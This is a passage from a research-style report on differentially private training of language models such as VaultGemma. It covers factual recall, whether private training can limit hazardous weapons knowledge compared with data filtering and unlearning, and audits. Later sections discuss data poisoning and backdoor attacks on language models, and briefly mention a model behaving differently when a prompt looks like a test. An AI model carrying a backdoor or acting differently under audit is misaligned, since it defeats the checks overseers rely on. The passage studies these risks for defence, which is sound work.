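| ARC-Challenge (hard science questions) | 25 | 26.45 | 38.31 | 39.78 | 11% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 | 28% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 | 39% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 | 58% |
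| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 50 | 62.04 | 68.75 | 61.80 | 64% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.00 | 77.37 | 70.51 | 66% |
| Social IQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | not given | 80% |

TriviaQA still shows one of the steepest losses, but losses on some other benchmarks are comparable. VaultGemma lost almost all of its lead over guessing on hard science questions and most of it on HellaSwag, which requires common sense more than specific facts.

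VaultGemma's 64% on BoolQ overstates its ability, because about 62% of the correct answers are "yes" and a model that always answered yes would score almost as well. BoolQ supplies a passage containing the answer, so a lack of stored facts can't explain this result. VaultGemma apparently couldn't use the passage.

However, compared with GPT-2, an older model of roughly similar overall quality, VaultGemma seems relatively good at facts. It was nearly twice as accurate on TriviaQA but did worse on HellaSwag and PIQA. Its advantage on facts could simply be due to its training data, which were far larger and more recent than GPT-2's.

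The GPT-2 scores are also somewhat doubtful. The technical report doesn't say where they came from, though it gives the number of example questions in the prompt for most of the tests. It shows GPT-2 beating Gemma 3 on the hard science questions but scoring 20 points lower on the easy ones, which is hard to believe. The number may be an error or come from a test with different settings. The documentation is inconsistent even for VaultGemma. The technical report lists its HellaSwag score as a test with no examples in the prompt, while Google's model card lists the same score as a test with ten. The GPT-2 column is therefore weak support for the claim that VaultGemma performs like a model from about five years earlier, though the claim may well be right.

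### How many repetitions a fact needs

Ramesh and colleagues tried to measure directly how often a fact has to appear in the training data before a private model learns it, which none of these tests shows. They planted 30 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country called Zephyria. The facts appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in each pass over the data, with five facts at each frequency. They trained GPT-2 for 15 passes, starting either from the public pretrained model or from random weights. They counted the facts at a given frequency as learned if the model gave the correct answers an average probability of at least 50%.

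| ε | Noise-batch ratio | Repetitions needed per pass, pretrained | Repetitions needed per pass, random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0 | 1 | not stated |
| 1,311 | 1 in 640 | 7 or 30 | 30 |
| 108 | 1 in 213 | not stated | more than 60 |
| 30 | 1 in 128 | 60 | more than 60 |
| 13 | 1 in 91 | more than 60 | more than 60 |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | more than 60 | more than 60 |

The paper gives the pretrained model's threshold at ε = 1,311 as 30 repetitions in one sentence and 7 in another, and the appendix doesn't resolve the difference. Seven seems more likely, because Ramesh and colleagues describe a stark gap between the pretrained model and the one trained from random weights, whose threshold was 30.

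Whichever is right, noise clearly raised the number of repetitions needed. Without noise, one sentence per pass (15 exposures in total) was enough, while at ε = 13 and below, 900 exposures weren't. This failure comes from DP-SGD and the way this experiment used it. The privacy guarantee doesn't require it, because the guarantee covers one sentence at a time, and at ε = 6 it puts practically no limit on what a model can learn from a group of 60 sentences.

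Ramesh and colleagues infer from this that models with meaningful privacy are unlikely to learn facts from sensitive data, and that the outlook for private pretraining is considerably worse. That goes too far, because the experiment was tiny. Each pass included only 580 planted sentences, and the reported values of ε are consistent with a dataset of about that size. A fact repeated 60 times made up a tenth of the data, a far larger share than any fact has in a real collection of web text, yet the model still didn't learn it.

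With so little data, a small ε requires a lot of noise. The GPT-2 experiment used batches of 64 sentences, while VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences. The noise in each averaged update was therefore about 13,000 times as large in the GPT-2 experiment at ε = 6 as in VaultGemma at ε = 2, even though VaultGemma's guarantee is stronger. A fact that appears in one of every million VaultGemma sequences would still appear in about 13,000 of them.

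A rough calculation for VaultGemma shows how many training sequences containing a fact it would take to equal the noise. Each sequence entered about four batches during training, so k sequences could push the weights in a given direction by at most 4k clipping thresholds. The accumulated noise in that direction has a standard deviation of about 0.614 × √100,000, or 194 clipping thresholds. Equaling it would take about 50 sequences, even if their gradients concerned only that fact. A real sequence of 1,024 tokens covers many things, so the true number is probably much higher for an isolated fact. It could be lower for a fact that the model can partly infer from others.

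The same calculation fails badly for GPT-2. At ε = 6, it predicts that about one repetition per pass would match the noise, but 60 repetitions weren't enough. One possible explanation is that DP-SGD, which adds noise to every trainable weight, harmed the network so much that it couldn't use even a strong signal. The learning rate may also have contributed, since Ramesh and colleagues report the same one throughout and private training is sensitive to it. The number of repetitions needed therefore depends on the amount of data, the batch size, the model and the training settings, as well as on ε.

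Ordinary models also don't learn everything they see once. In the experiment by Noor and colleagues, a Llama model fine-tuned without differential privacy reproduced few of the secrets that appeared five times in the data and nearly all of those that appeared twenty times. GPT-2 needed a similar number of exposures, 15, when trained without noise. But both tests repeated identical text in small datasets. In web-scale pretraining, a fact appears among trillions of other tokens and in many different wordings, so these numbers can't serve as a non-private baseline for VaultGemma.

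### Whether facts suffer more than reasoning

Private training may harm factual recall more than reasoning, because a rule of logic can help with thousands of different documents, whose gradients then agree, while the name of a company's chief executive helps with only a few. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that ordinary models store such rules and facts differently.

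They looked at *curvature*, which measures how sharply a model's loss changes when its weights move in a certain direction. Directions that many kinds of text rely on have high curvature on average. Directions that matter for only a few examples have low average curvature, because each one is irrelevant to almost all of the data. Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from three layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. They then measured how much of its original performance remained:

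| Ability | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source provided | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

Accuracy fell more on rarer facts. It fell by 78% on the chief executives of companies, one of the rarest relations tested, but hardly changed on the largest cities of countries. The ranking by rarity is approximate because it comes from a related model trained on different data.

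A private model would lose rare facts and keep its ability to reason if DP-SGD mainly prevented these narrowly used components from forming, but removing components from a finished model isn't the same as training with noise. An ordinary model learns to reason from gradients without added noise, and removing the components afterward leaves that ability intact. A private model has to learn everything through noisy updates, including grammar and how to use a passage in its prompt. The comparison may also fail for arithmetic, which depended heavily on the removed components. Sums are common in training data, so private training wouldn't necessarily prevent a model from learning them.

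VaultGemma doesn't show the pattern that Merullo and colleagues found. It did poorly on trivia, but it also gained nothing from BoolQ's passages and lost most of Gemma 3's advantage on HellaSwag. A model this small may be too weak overall for the benchmarks to test its reasoning separately. The benchmarks also mix abilities, since a hard science question may require both a fact and an inference. None of them focuses on arithmetic.

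It is therefore unsettled whether private training harms facts more than reasoning. The case is stronger for rare facts, because the privacy guarantee itself supports it for facts in a single record, and the results on planted facts and new Wikipedia articles support it for facts in a few records. But no one has plotted VaultGemma's accuracy against how often each fact appears in its training data. To separate facts from reasoning, researchers could take a private model and an ordinary model with the same average loss and ask both the same questions, with and without the source passage. If private training mainly removes facts, the gap between the models should nearly close when they have the passage.

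## Whether private training could limit hazardous knowledge

Private training might limit what a model learns about weapons, because information that could help someone build one is rare in public text and private training suppresses rare details. The developer also wouldn't have to find the dangerous documents, which is the hardest part of most other methods.

How well private training limits hazardous knowledge depends on how many training records contain a dangerous detail, and on whether a model could infer that detail without those records.

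### The missing test

The usual test of hazardous knowledge is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Its four-way multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the biology part, WMDP-Bio, and stress that it measures factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A model can also get 46% of the questions right without that knowledge, by always choosing the longest answer. They therefore added a stricter version that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare the options.

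No published experiment seems to have scored a privately trained model on WMDP. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested invented facts and Wikipedia topics instead.

Anyone could run the simplest version of the test by giving VaultGemma the WMDP-Bio questions, but a low score would prove little. VaultGemma barely beat guessing on hard science questions, so it would probably do badly on WMDP-Bio even if the facts were common. O'Brien and colleagues needed 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens to bring an ordinary model to 50%.

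A fairer test would compare VaultGemma with a non-private model that has the same average loss, a comparison the extraction tests also lacked. Both models would answer WMDP-Bio and a set of harmless biology questions about equally rare facts. If VaultGemma did worse on both sets, that would suggest that private training suppresses rare facts in general. If the two models scored the same, private training would have had no effect beyond making the model weaker.

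A test that needs less compute could start from the models that O'Brien and colleagues released, whose training data left out most text of this kind. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on biology papers with DP-SGD and another without it, then compare what each learned.

### How often the detail occurs

Suppose first that a dangerous detail appears in only one training sequence and nothing else in the data helps to predict it. DP handles this case well, because Feldman's limit at ε = 2 keeps the model unlikely to produce a detail that is hard to guess. The limit still holds if someone downloads the model and fine-tunes it on other text for months, because DP guarantees survive post-processing. Most of the alternatives below have only test results to support them.

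Even here, the guarantee does little to limit multiple-choice scores. A model that never saw the sequence would guess right 25% of the time, and ε = 2 allows training on the sequence to raise that to about 90%. A private model could therefore do very well on WMDP without violating its guarantee.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a detail appears in a handful of sequences, and for VaultGemma it is gone by the twelfth copy. The noise may still hide the detail, as it hid phone numbers with fifty copies in Noor and colleagues' experiment. But they only prompted the models, and didn't test whether a trace too faint to show up in an answer might help a model relearn the detail during fine-tuning.

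The hopeful argument fails for knowledge that appears in hundreds of documents, because DP allows a model to learn what many records share. Calling such knowledge "rare" is misleading, since a subject that takes up 0.01% of VaultGemma's training data would still fill about 1.3 million sequences. The collection of biology papers that accompanies WMDP-Bio has 24,453 documents, so a whole research literature probably covers much of what the benchmark tests. The problem also grows with the dataset. By the rough calculation for VaultGemma, a fact must appear in a certain number of sequences to match the noise, whatever share of the data they make up. A dataset ten times as large would probably contain more details that reach that number.

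The relevant text can also be scattered through documents about other things. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French although its training documents were in English, with an occasional French phrase.

Finally, a model may be able to infer the detail from common science. DP doesn't prevent this, because the inference doesn't depend on any one record. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider this a basic limit on any method of removing knowledge, since a model may rebuild the removed knowledge by combining harmless facts. Private training could prevent some of these inferences by making the model worse at reasoning, but developers are trying to fix that weakness.

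Private training could therefore keep a model from learning hazardous details that appear in one document, and perhaps those that appear in a few. These details may be disproportionately important, because rarely repeated details are also hard for an attacker to find. But private training wouldn't keep a model from learning a hazardous subject that is widely documented.

### What else the noise removes

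DP-SGD doesn't distinguish dangerous details from harmless ones, so it would suppress a rare drug interaction as readily as a step in making a weapon. Adding enough noise to remove the hazardous details also removes harmless facts that are equally rare, and it reduces accuracy on small groups. Private pretraining also takes much more compute.

A model that lacks a fact may still answer, as the privately fine-tuned models did when they wrote about new Wikipedia topics. A false answer might hinder an attacker, but it could endanger someone who asks whether a laboratory procedure is safe.

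Deleting the relevant training data causes the same problem. Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the training data of small models, which then gave some fluent but completely false answers to health questions. However, the researchers could train these models to refuse. After the same refusal training, the version trained with medical tokens replaced by a placeholder refused medical questions about twice as often as an ordinary model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn in this case because the model only has to separate material it has trained on from material it hasn't.

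A privately trained model may not have such a clear boundary between what it has and hasn't learned, because it has trained on every subject and learned the common facts in each better than the rare ones. It could still learn to refuse all questions about a hazardous subject, but recognizing which facts it failed to learn seems harder.

### Removing chosen knowledge

The most direct alternative is to delete hazardous text before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this as follows:

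1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 biology papers.
2. A program flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms.
3. The strong filter deleted all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to rescue harmless ones in the last phase of training.
4. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained.

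On the stricter version of WMDP-Bio, the filtered models scored no better than chance, with no loss on unrelated benchmarks. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. The version of the filtering pipeline that included the classifier used less than 1% of the training compute.

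O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't many in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, because the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. They also suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere.

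Filtering also does unintended damage, but mostly to knowledge of neighboring subjects. Rathi and Radford tried to reduce this damage by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. When the two methods reduced medical knowledge equally, removing tokens did less harm to the models' knowledge of biology.

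#### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Every filter misses some documents. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make these misses less harmful by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labeled as belonging to that subject updates only the reserved weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabeled text can update the whole network, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialize, they absorb much of what the model learns from the missed documents.

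Researchers removed knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn the subject, as many as after strict filtering. A model treated with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which trains a finished model to scramble its internal representation of unwanted text, needed only 50. The first method carried a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training compute. The models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score.

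Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a removable module for each of four subjects, including virology and nuclear physics. When only half of the data had labels, the model without the relevant modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model would after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered data did as well as an ordinary model would after 85% of its training, because it had learned from all the unlabeled documents. They warn that if a dangerous ability overlaps too much with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them.

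The newest results concern models that already exist. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked with mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks called experts. Their method, REX, adds new experts, trains them on hazardous text while the original experts train on general text, and then deletes the new ones. A light round of RMU cleans up what remains. These are the WMDP-Bio scores in percent before and after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning:

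| Model | Original | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |

The loss of general knowledge was small. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, and most of the drop was in biology and health.

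However, the comparison after fine-tuning favors REX because Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the RMU models directly but fine-tuned the REX models with the hazardous experts still attached, then removed the experts. The results show that a developer can keep training the full model without much hazardous knowledge spreading into the public version, but not what would happen if an attacker downloaded and fine-tuned the public version.

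#### Private training as a backup for a filter

Private training might be more useful after filtering than instead of it. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier that O'Brien and colleagues built catches 98% of hazardous documents, although more than half of what it flags is harmless. If 100 documents, each one sequence long, contain a certain detail, about two would get past such a filter. VaultGemma's guarantee for two sequences is ε = 4, which still strongly protects a detail that is hard to guess. With 1,000 documents, about 20 would get through, and the guarantee would no longer provide any meaningful protection.

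This estimate assumes that the filter misses documents at random. In practice it probably misses the same unusual wording repeatedly, so some details would survive in many more copies. Reserving weights for the unwanted subject also limits the damage from missed documents, and takes a small fraction of the compute that private pretraining does.

### Protecting marked text or a whole corpus

*Selective* DP can also reduce the performance lost to privacy, by protecting only tokens marked as sensitive, such as names or account numbers. Its guarantee compares datasets that differ only in the sensitive parts of one record, so the algorithm can learn from the other tokens without noise. In *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2021), a small model trained on Wikipedia text with selective DP at ε ≈ 4.9 had a perplexity of 160, compared with 306 for standard DP-SGD and 61 without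 privacy. *Context-Aware Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (2023) extends the idea by predicting which sentences are sensitive from their context.

A developer could use selective DP to mark hazardous passages instead of personal ones. That would spare most harmless rare knowledge, but someone would have to find the hazardous passages first, and avoiding that work was the main attraction of the hopeful argument. Selective DP would not limit what the model learns from passages the developer missed. Deleting the passages the developer did find would be simpler, and selective DP would still let the model learn whatever many of them have in common. This might be an advantage for text that mixes useful science with a few dangerous specifics, if the science recurs across documents and the specifics don't.

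To suppress what hazardous documents share, the guarantee has to cover all of them together. Group privacy can't provide this. For 24,453 documents at ε = 2 each, it gives ε = 48,906. The developer would instead have to define the whole hazardous corpus H as one record. The guarantee would then be

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D∖H) ∈ S) + δ,

where D∖H is the training data without the corpus. At ε = 2, and with a negligible δ, a detail in thousands of these documents would get the same protection as a detail in a single one of VaultGemma's sequences.

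M(D∖H) is a model trained on data with the hazardous documents filtered out. As ε and δ approach zero, the private model's behavior approaches that of the filtered model, and the hazardous documents contribute almost nothing, useful or harmful. To achieve this, the algorithm would have to clip the documents' combined influence and add enough noise to hide what remains. Leaving the documents out removes their influence completely, without added noise. Both approaches need the same list of documents, and neither prevents the model from inferring a detail from the rest of the data.

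### What unlearning guarantees

*Machine unlearning* tries to remove the influence of certain data from a model that has already trained on them. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define it by comparison with retraining. Let A be the training algorithm, F the data to forget and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is *exact* if U produces models with the same probability distribution as A(D∖F), which means retraining from scratch without F. Approximate definitions relax this, and the version based on DP requires

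Pr(U(A(D), F) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D∖F) ∈ S) + δ,

as well as the same inequality with the two sides exchanged.

A privately trained model meets this definition for any single record even if U does nothing, because the inequality is then the DP guarantee. For several records, group privacy gives a guarantee that weakens as the number of records grows. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this as a formal bound on a model's *deletion capacity*, roughly the amount of data a developer can delete before the guarantee fails or the model becomes too inaccurate.

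The definition of differential privacy (DP) suits the case of a person who wants their own records removed better than it suits hazardous knowledge. Xu and colleagues point out that a fact may come from records nobody has identified, and that DP doesn't remove particular information on later request. Barez and colleagues likewise consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because the data to remove are specific and identifiable.

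#### Training privately in order to unlearn later

*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) uses DP to reduce the computation needed to delete data later. The developer first trains a base model with DP, either with DP-SGD or on text in which a private algorithm has replaced revealing phrases. The developer then fine-tunes this model on the original data to recover accuracy, and deploys the result. When a deletion request arrives, the developer fine-tunes the base model again without the unwanted data. Al Mahmud and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of full retraining with about half the computation.

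The deleted data still influenced the base model, so the guarantee is only as strong as the base model's ε. At ε = 0 forgetting would be exact, but the base model would have learned nothing from the data, so starting from it would save no work. For one person's record, a moderate ε may be a sensible compromise. If thousands of documents cover a hazardous subject, the base model may already have learned it, and no deletion request would change that. The deployed model also has no DP guarantee before the request, and a developer can't recall copies already downloaded.

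#### Damaging the weights before distillation

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) describe a method that uses noise without providing DP in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They start from the finding that ordinary unlearning mostly hides knowledge. They trained two models to give almost the same answers as a model that had never seen the unwanted data. The model that already had the unwanted skill relearned it quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned it slowly. Tests of a model's answers can therefore miss knowledge that remains in its weights.

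Their method, UNDO, has three steps:

1. Apply ordinary unlearning, which gives a model with weights θ that no longer shows the unwanted knowledge.
2. Make a damaged copy with the weights (1 − α)θ + αβN, where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β scales the noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged model's outputs on ordinary text.

More damage makes the unwanted knowledge harder to recover but takes more compute to repair. In tests with language and arithmetic, UNDO at its strongest setting matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

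This is an experimental result, with no formal guarantee. UNDO doesn't limit how much any record influenced the weights or match the noise to such a limit. The amount of noise mattered less than the overall damage. In the WMDP tests, Lee and colleagues set β to zero, so they added no random noise and only shrank every weight by a quarter. The model became harder to retrain on hazardous material, but its MMLU score fell by about 5%. Other methods achieved a similar trade-off in that test.

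### What a model can look up

Training can't remove information that a model receives during use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each question with the abstract of a paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well, although they hadn't learned the material in training. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made them much worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

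DP wouldn't help here either, because its guarantee covers only the training data. VaultGemma might fail such a test, since it seemed unable to use the passages in BoolQ, but a better private model presumably wouldn't. O'Brien and colleagues note that an attacker who can give a model a search tool could also search without the model, which limits how much the model adds. The model could still help the attacker by explaining or combining what it finds. Xu and colleagues argue that removing information from a deployed system also means checking its document stores, caches and saved memories, because any of these can bring back what the model has lost.

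## Whether private training helps or hinders audits of a model's behavior

A *behavioral audit* tests a model, or traces its behavior to its training data, to learn how it will act in use. An auditor might measure how often a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, or look for the training documents behind a strange answer. Privacy auditing instead uses attacks to estimate ε.

Private training limits how much any single record affects the model, so the model's behavior on training examples should resemble its behavior on new ones. This could help audits, but it could also hinder checks that work by finding traces of single records. Most of the experiments below used small image classifiers, so applying their results to chatbots takes some guesswork.

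### Behavior on training data and on new data

An ordinary model can behave well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind. Kulynych and colleagues, who developed DP-IS-SGD, based that method on a property called *distributional generalization*. A training algorithm T has this property with a gap of at most γ if, for every measurement φ that gives a number between 0 and 1,

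|E[φ(z, T(S)) for z from S] − E[φ(z, T(S)) for fresh z]| ≤ γ.

S is a random training set, and z is a fresh example from the same source. If φ measures the model's error, this is ordinary generalization. But φ can also measure whether a chatbot refuses a request, or whether a classifier still labels an image correctly after someone distorts it.

The proof has two steps. First, suppose that replacing one training record changes the probability of any outcome of training by at most γ. Swapping a training example for a fresh one then hardly changes the model, so no measurement can differ by more than γ, on average, between the two. Second, an (ε, δ) guarantee for replacing one record provides this stability with

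γ = (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

Kulynych and colleagues prove that this formula is the best possible. It improves on a simpler bound, e^ε − 1 + δ, which already exceeds 1 at ε = 0.7.

With δ = 0, this is the formula that limits the gap between training and test accuracy, so γ is about 0.76 at ε = 2. That limit alone would allow a chatbot that refuses 95% of the dangerous requests in its training data to refuse only 19% of new ones. The DP inequality gives a better limit for rare failures, because the failure rate on new requests can be at most e^ε times the rate on training requests. At ε = 2, a failure rate of 5% on training requests allows at most 37% on new ones, and a rate of 0.1% allows at most 0.74%. At ε = 8, even a rate of 0.1% on training requests allows any rate on new ones.

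Noise can narrow the gap between training and test performance even without a formal guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 to withstand small distortions designed to cause errors. With standard training of this kind, accuracy was about 30 points higher on distorted training images than on distorted test images. Adding noise to the gradients, without clipping them, reduced the difference to less than 10 points. A small amount of noise also improved accuracy on the distorted test images, though stopping training early worked about as well.

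An auditor who has fresh examples can test the model on them, so this property is mainly useful when fresh examples are scarce. It is less useful for rare groups. If a group makes up 1% of the data, its error rate could rise from 0 to 100% while the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point. Kulynych and colleagues prove a separate result for small groups. Like the main theorem, though, it concerns the average over many datasets and training runs, while an auditor usually has to judge one finished model.

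The theorem also requires the fresh examples to come from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't cover users who write new kinds of prompt, or a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Auditors often worry most about these cases.

### Finding unusual records

A model that hasn't memorized its unusual training examples will predict them badly, which makes them easier to find. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection Via Differential Privacy*, tested this by mixing images of letters into a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct the images, then ranked the images by how badly it reconstructed them. A detection score of 100 means that every letter ranked above every digit:

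| Share of letters | No privacy | Clipping only | Noise multiplier 5 | Noise multiplier 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 65.9 |
| 0.5% | 92.1 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
| 5% | 84.3 | 83.9 | 96.8 | 86.6 |
| 10% | 72.2 | 77.8 | 95.3 | 88.5 |

The ordinary network learned to reconstruct the letters once there were enough of them. Moderate noise largely prevented this, but at the highest noise level the network also reconstructed digits poorly.

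Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much worse a private model should do on outliers than on normal data. The bound supports the general idea but can't explain these results, because with 60,000 images and 95% confidence it is above zero only if ε is less than about 0.0015.

They then applied private training to an existing system that detects faults in computer logs. The system predicts the next log entry and raises an alarm if the actual entry isn't among the most likely. As originally published, it missed 619 of 16,838 abnormal sessions and raised 833 false alarms. One private version missed 383 with 762 false alarms, and another missed 123 with 1,040. The training data contained only normal sessions, so the improvement can't have come from ignoring anomalies in it. More likely, the private model gave lower probabilities to rare sequences in general.

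An auditor could use a private model in this way to choose which training records to inspect. But the selection would also include valid examples from small groups, because DP-SGD suppresses those too. Du and colleagues point out that they rely on the effect that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described as disparate impact. A person would still have to decide whether each record is harmful or merely rare.

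### Poisoned records

*Data poisoning* means tampering with training records to give a model unwanted behavior. Unwanted behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger is called a *backdoor*, and ordinary tests can easily miss it. Preventing backdoors would therefore make audit results more reliable.

Du and colleagues added altered, mislabeled images to the digits and trained a classifier on them. They measured how well the classifier's error identified the poisoned images, and how often the backdoor worked:

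| Share poisoned | Detection score, no privacy | Detection score, clipping only | Backdoor success, no privacy | Backdoor success, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 73.0 | 91.2 | 47.9% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 27.0 | 92.1 | 97.1% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 14.9 | 95.3 | 98.1% | 0.3% |

Accuracy on clean images fell only from about 99% to between 97% and 98%. Adding noise of up to a tenth of the clipping threshold, which is too little to provide meaningful privacy, made little further difference, so most of the benefit came from clipping. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, cites earlier findings that poisoned examples produce longer gradients that point in unusual directions, which would explain why clipping helps.

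Clipping worked against 3,000 poisoned images, which is surprising because private networks had learned to recognize most 8s from only 500 examples. A likely reason is that each poisoned image closely resembled many correctly labeled ones, whose gradients opposed its own. A backdoor that doesn't conflict with the rest of the data might be harder to suppress.

#### Whether privacy itself protects

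Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that DP isn't a defense in its own right. They tested a private version of logistic regression that adds a random term to the function that training minimizes, instead of clipping gradients. On a scale where 0 means an attack had no effect and 1 means it did as much harm as it does to an ordinary model, the private model's median score was 9.2 at ε = 2 and 27.3 at ε = 0.5. Stronger privacy apparently made the model more vulnerable. A model trained with clipping alone, at a threshold of 0.1 or higher, was more robust than an ordinary one in 45% to 60% of cases.

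However, their score compares the poisoned private model with an *ordinary* model trained on clean data, so it counts errors that private training would have caused even without an attack. This makes sense for someone choosing between the two training methods, since a wrong answer is harmful whatever its cause. But the score doesn't show that poisoned records had more influence on the private model. Oprea and Jagielski note that earlier work found little difference between private models trained on poisoned and clean data.

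In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) measure an attack by its "cost", which is lower the closer the trained model comes to what the attacker wants. They prove that when δ = 0 and the cost can't be negative, changing k records can reduce the expected cost by at most a factor of e^(kε). This is group privacy applied to poisoning, so the guarantee weakens exponentially as k or ε grows. At ε = 0.1, an attacker needs to change at least 24 records to reduce the cost tenfold, but at ε = 2 the theorem rules out a tenfold reduction only for an attacker who changes a single record. In their experiments, private models resisted attacks better than the theorem requires, though attacks that changed enough records still worked.

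*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) turns such limits into certificates for individual predictions. Suppose 99.9% of private training runs at ε = 1 produce a model that classifies a given image correctly. Adding six records can raise the share of wrong answers from 0.1% to at most about 40%, so the majority answer stays correct. With seven, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. The paper derives stronger certificates for DP-SGD by using its exact privacy loss and treating added and removed records separately.

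The certificate covers a majority vote over many private models, and estimating that vote requires training many of them. The paper did this for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Doing the same for a large language model would be prohibitively expensive, and users normally get one model instead of a vote.

#### A few records or a few hundred

These guarantees are useful against an attacker who controls a few records, but a few hundred can be enough to attack a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using larger datasets for larger models. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor, while 100 did not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned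 examples also mattered more than their share of the data.

For 250 records at ε = 2, group privacy gives ε = 500, which is no useful guarantee. The noise might still hinder a backdoor attack that uses that many records. By the earlier rough calculation for VaultGemma, 250 sequences whose gradients all pointed the same way could push the weights about five times as far as the accumulated noise. Real gradients would be less aligned, so it's hard to predict whether private pretraining would stop the attack. An auditor shouldn't treat a small ε as evidence that a model has no backdoor.

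### Checks that look for memorized text

Some benchmark files contain a *canary string*, a unique random code. Developers can filter out files that contain it before training, and auditors can check whether a model completes the code. If it does, the benchmark was almost certainly in the training data, so a high score may reflect memorized answers.

When a model is trained privately, its failure to complete a random code included with a set of test questions is much weaker evidence that it hasn't learned the answers. VaultGemma's guarantee, for example, makes it almost impossible for the model to complete a random code that occurs in one training sequence, but still allows it to learn the answer to a multiple-choice question from one sequence. The questions may also circulate in many documents that don't contain the code, so the model could learn the answers without seeing the code.

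If auditors care mainly about the score, they can avoid the problem by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that does equally well on the new questions probably gained little from seeing the old ones. A much lower score on the new questions would suggest contamination, even if the model can't recite any of the old ones.

#### Tests for unlicensed data

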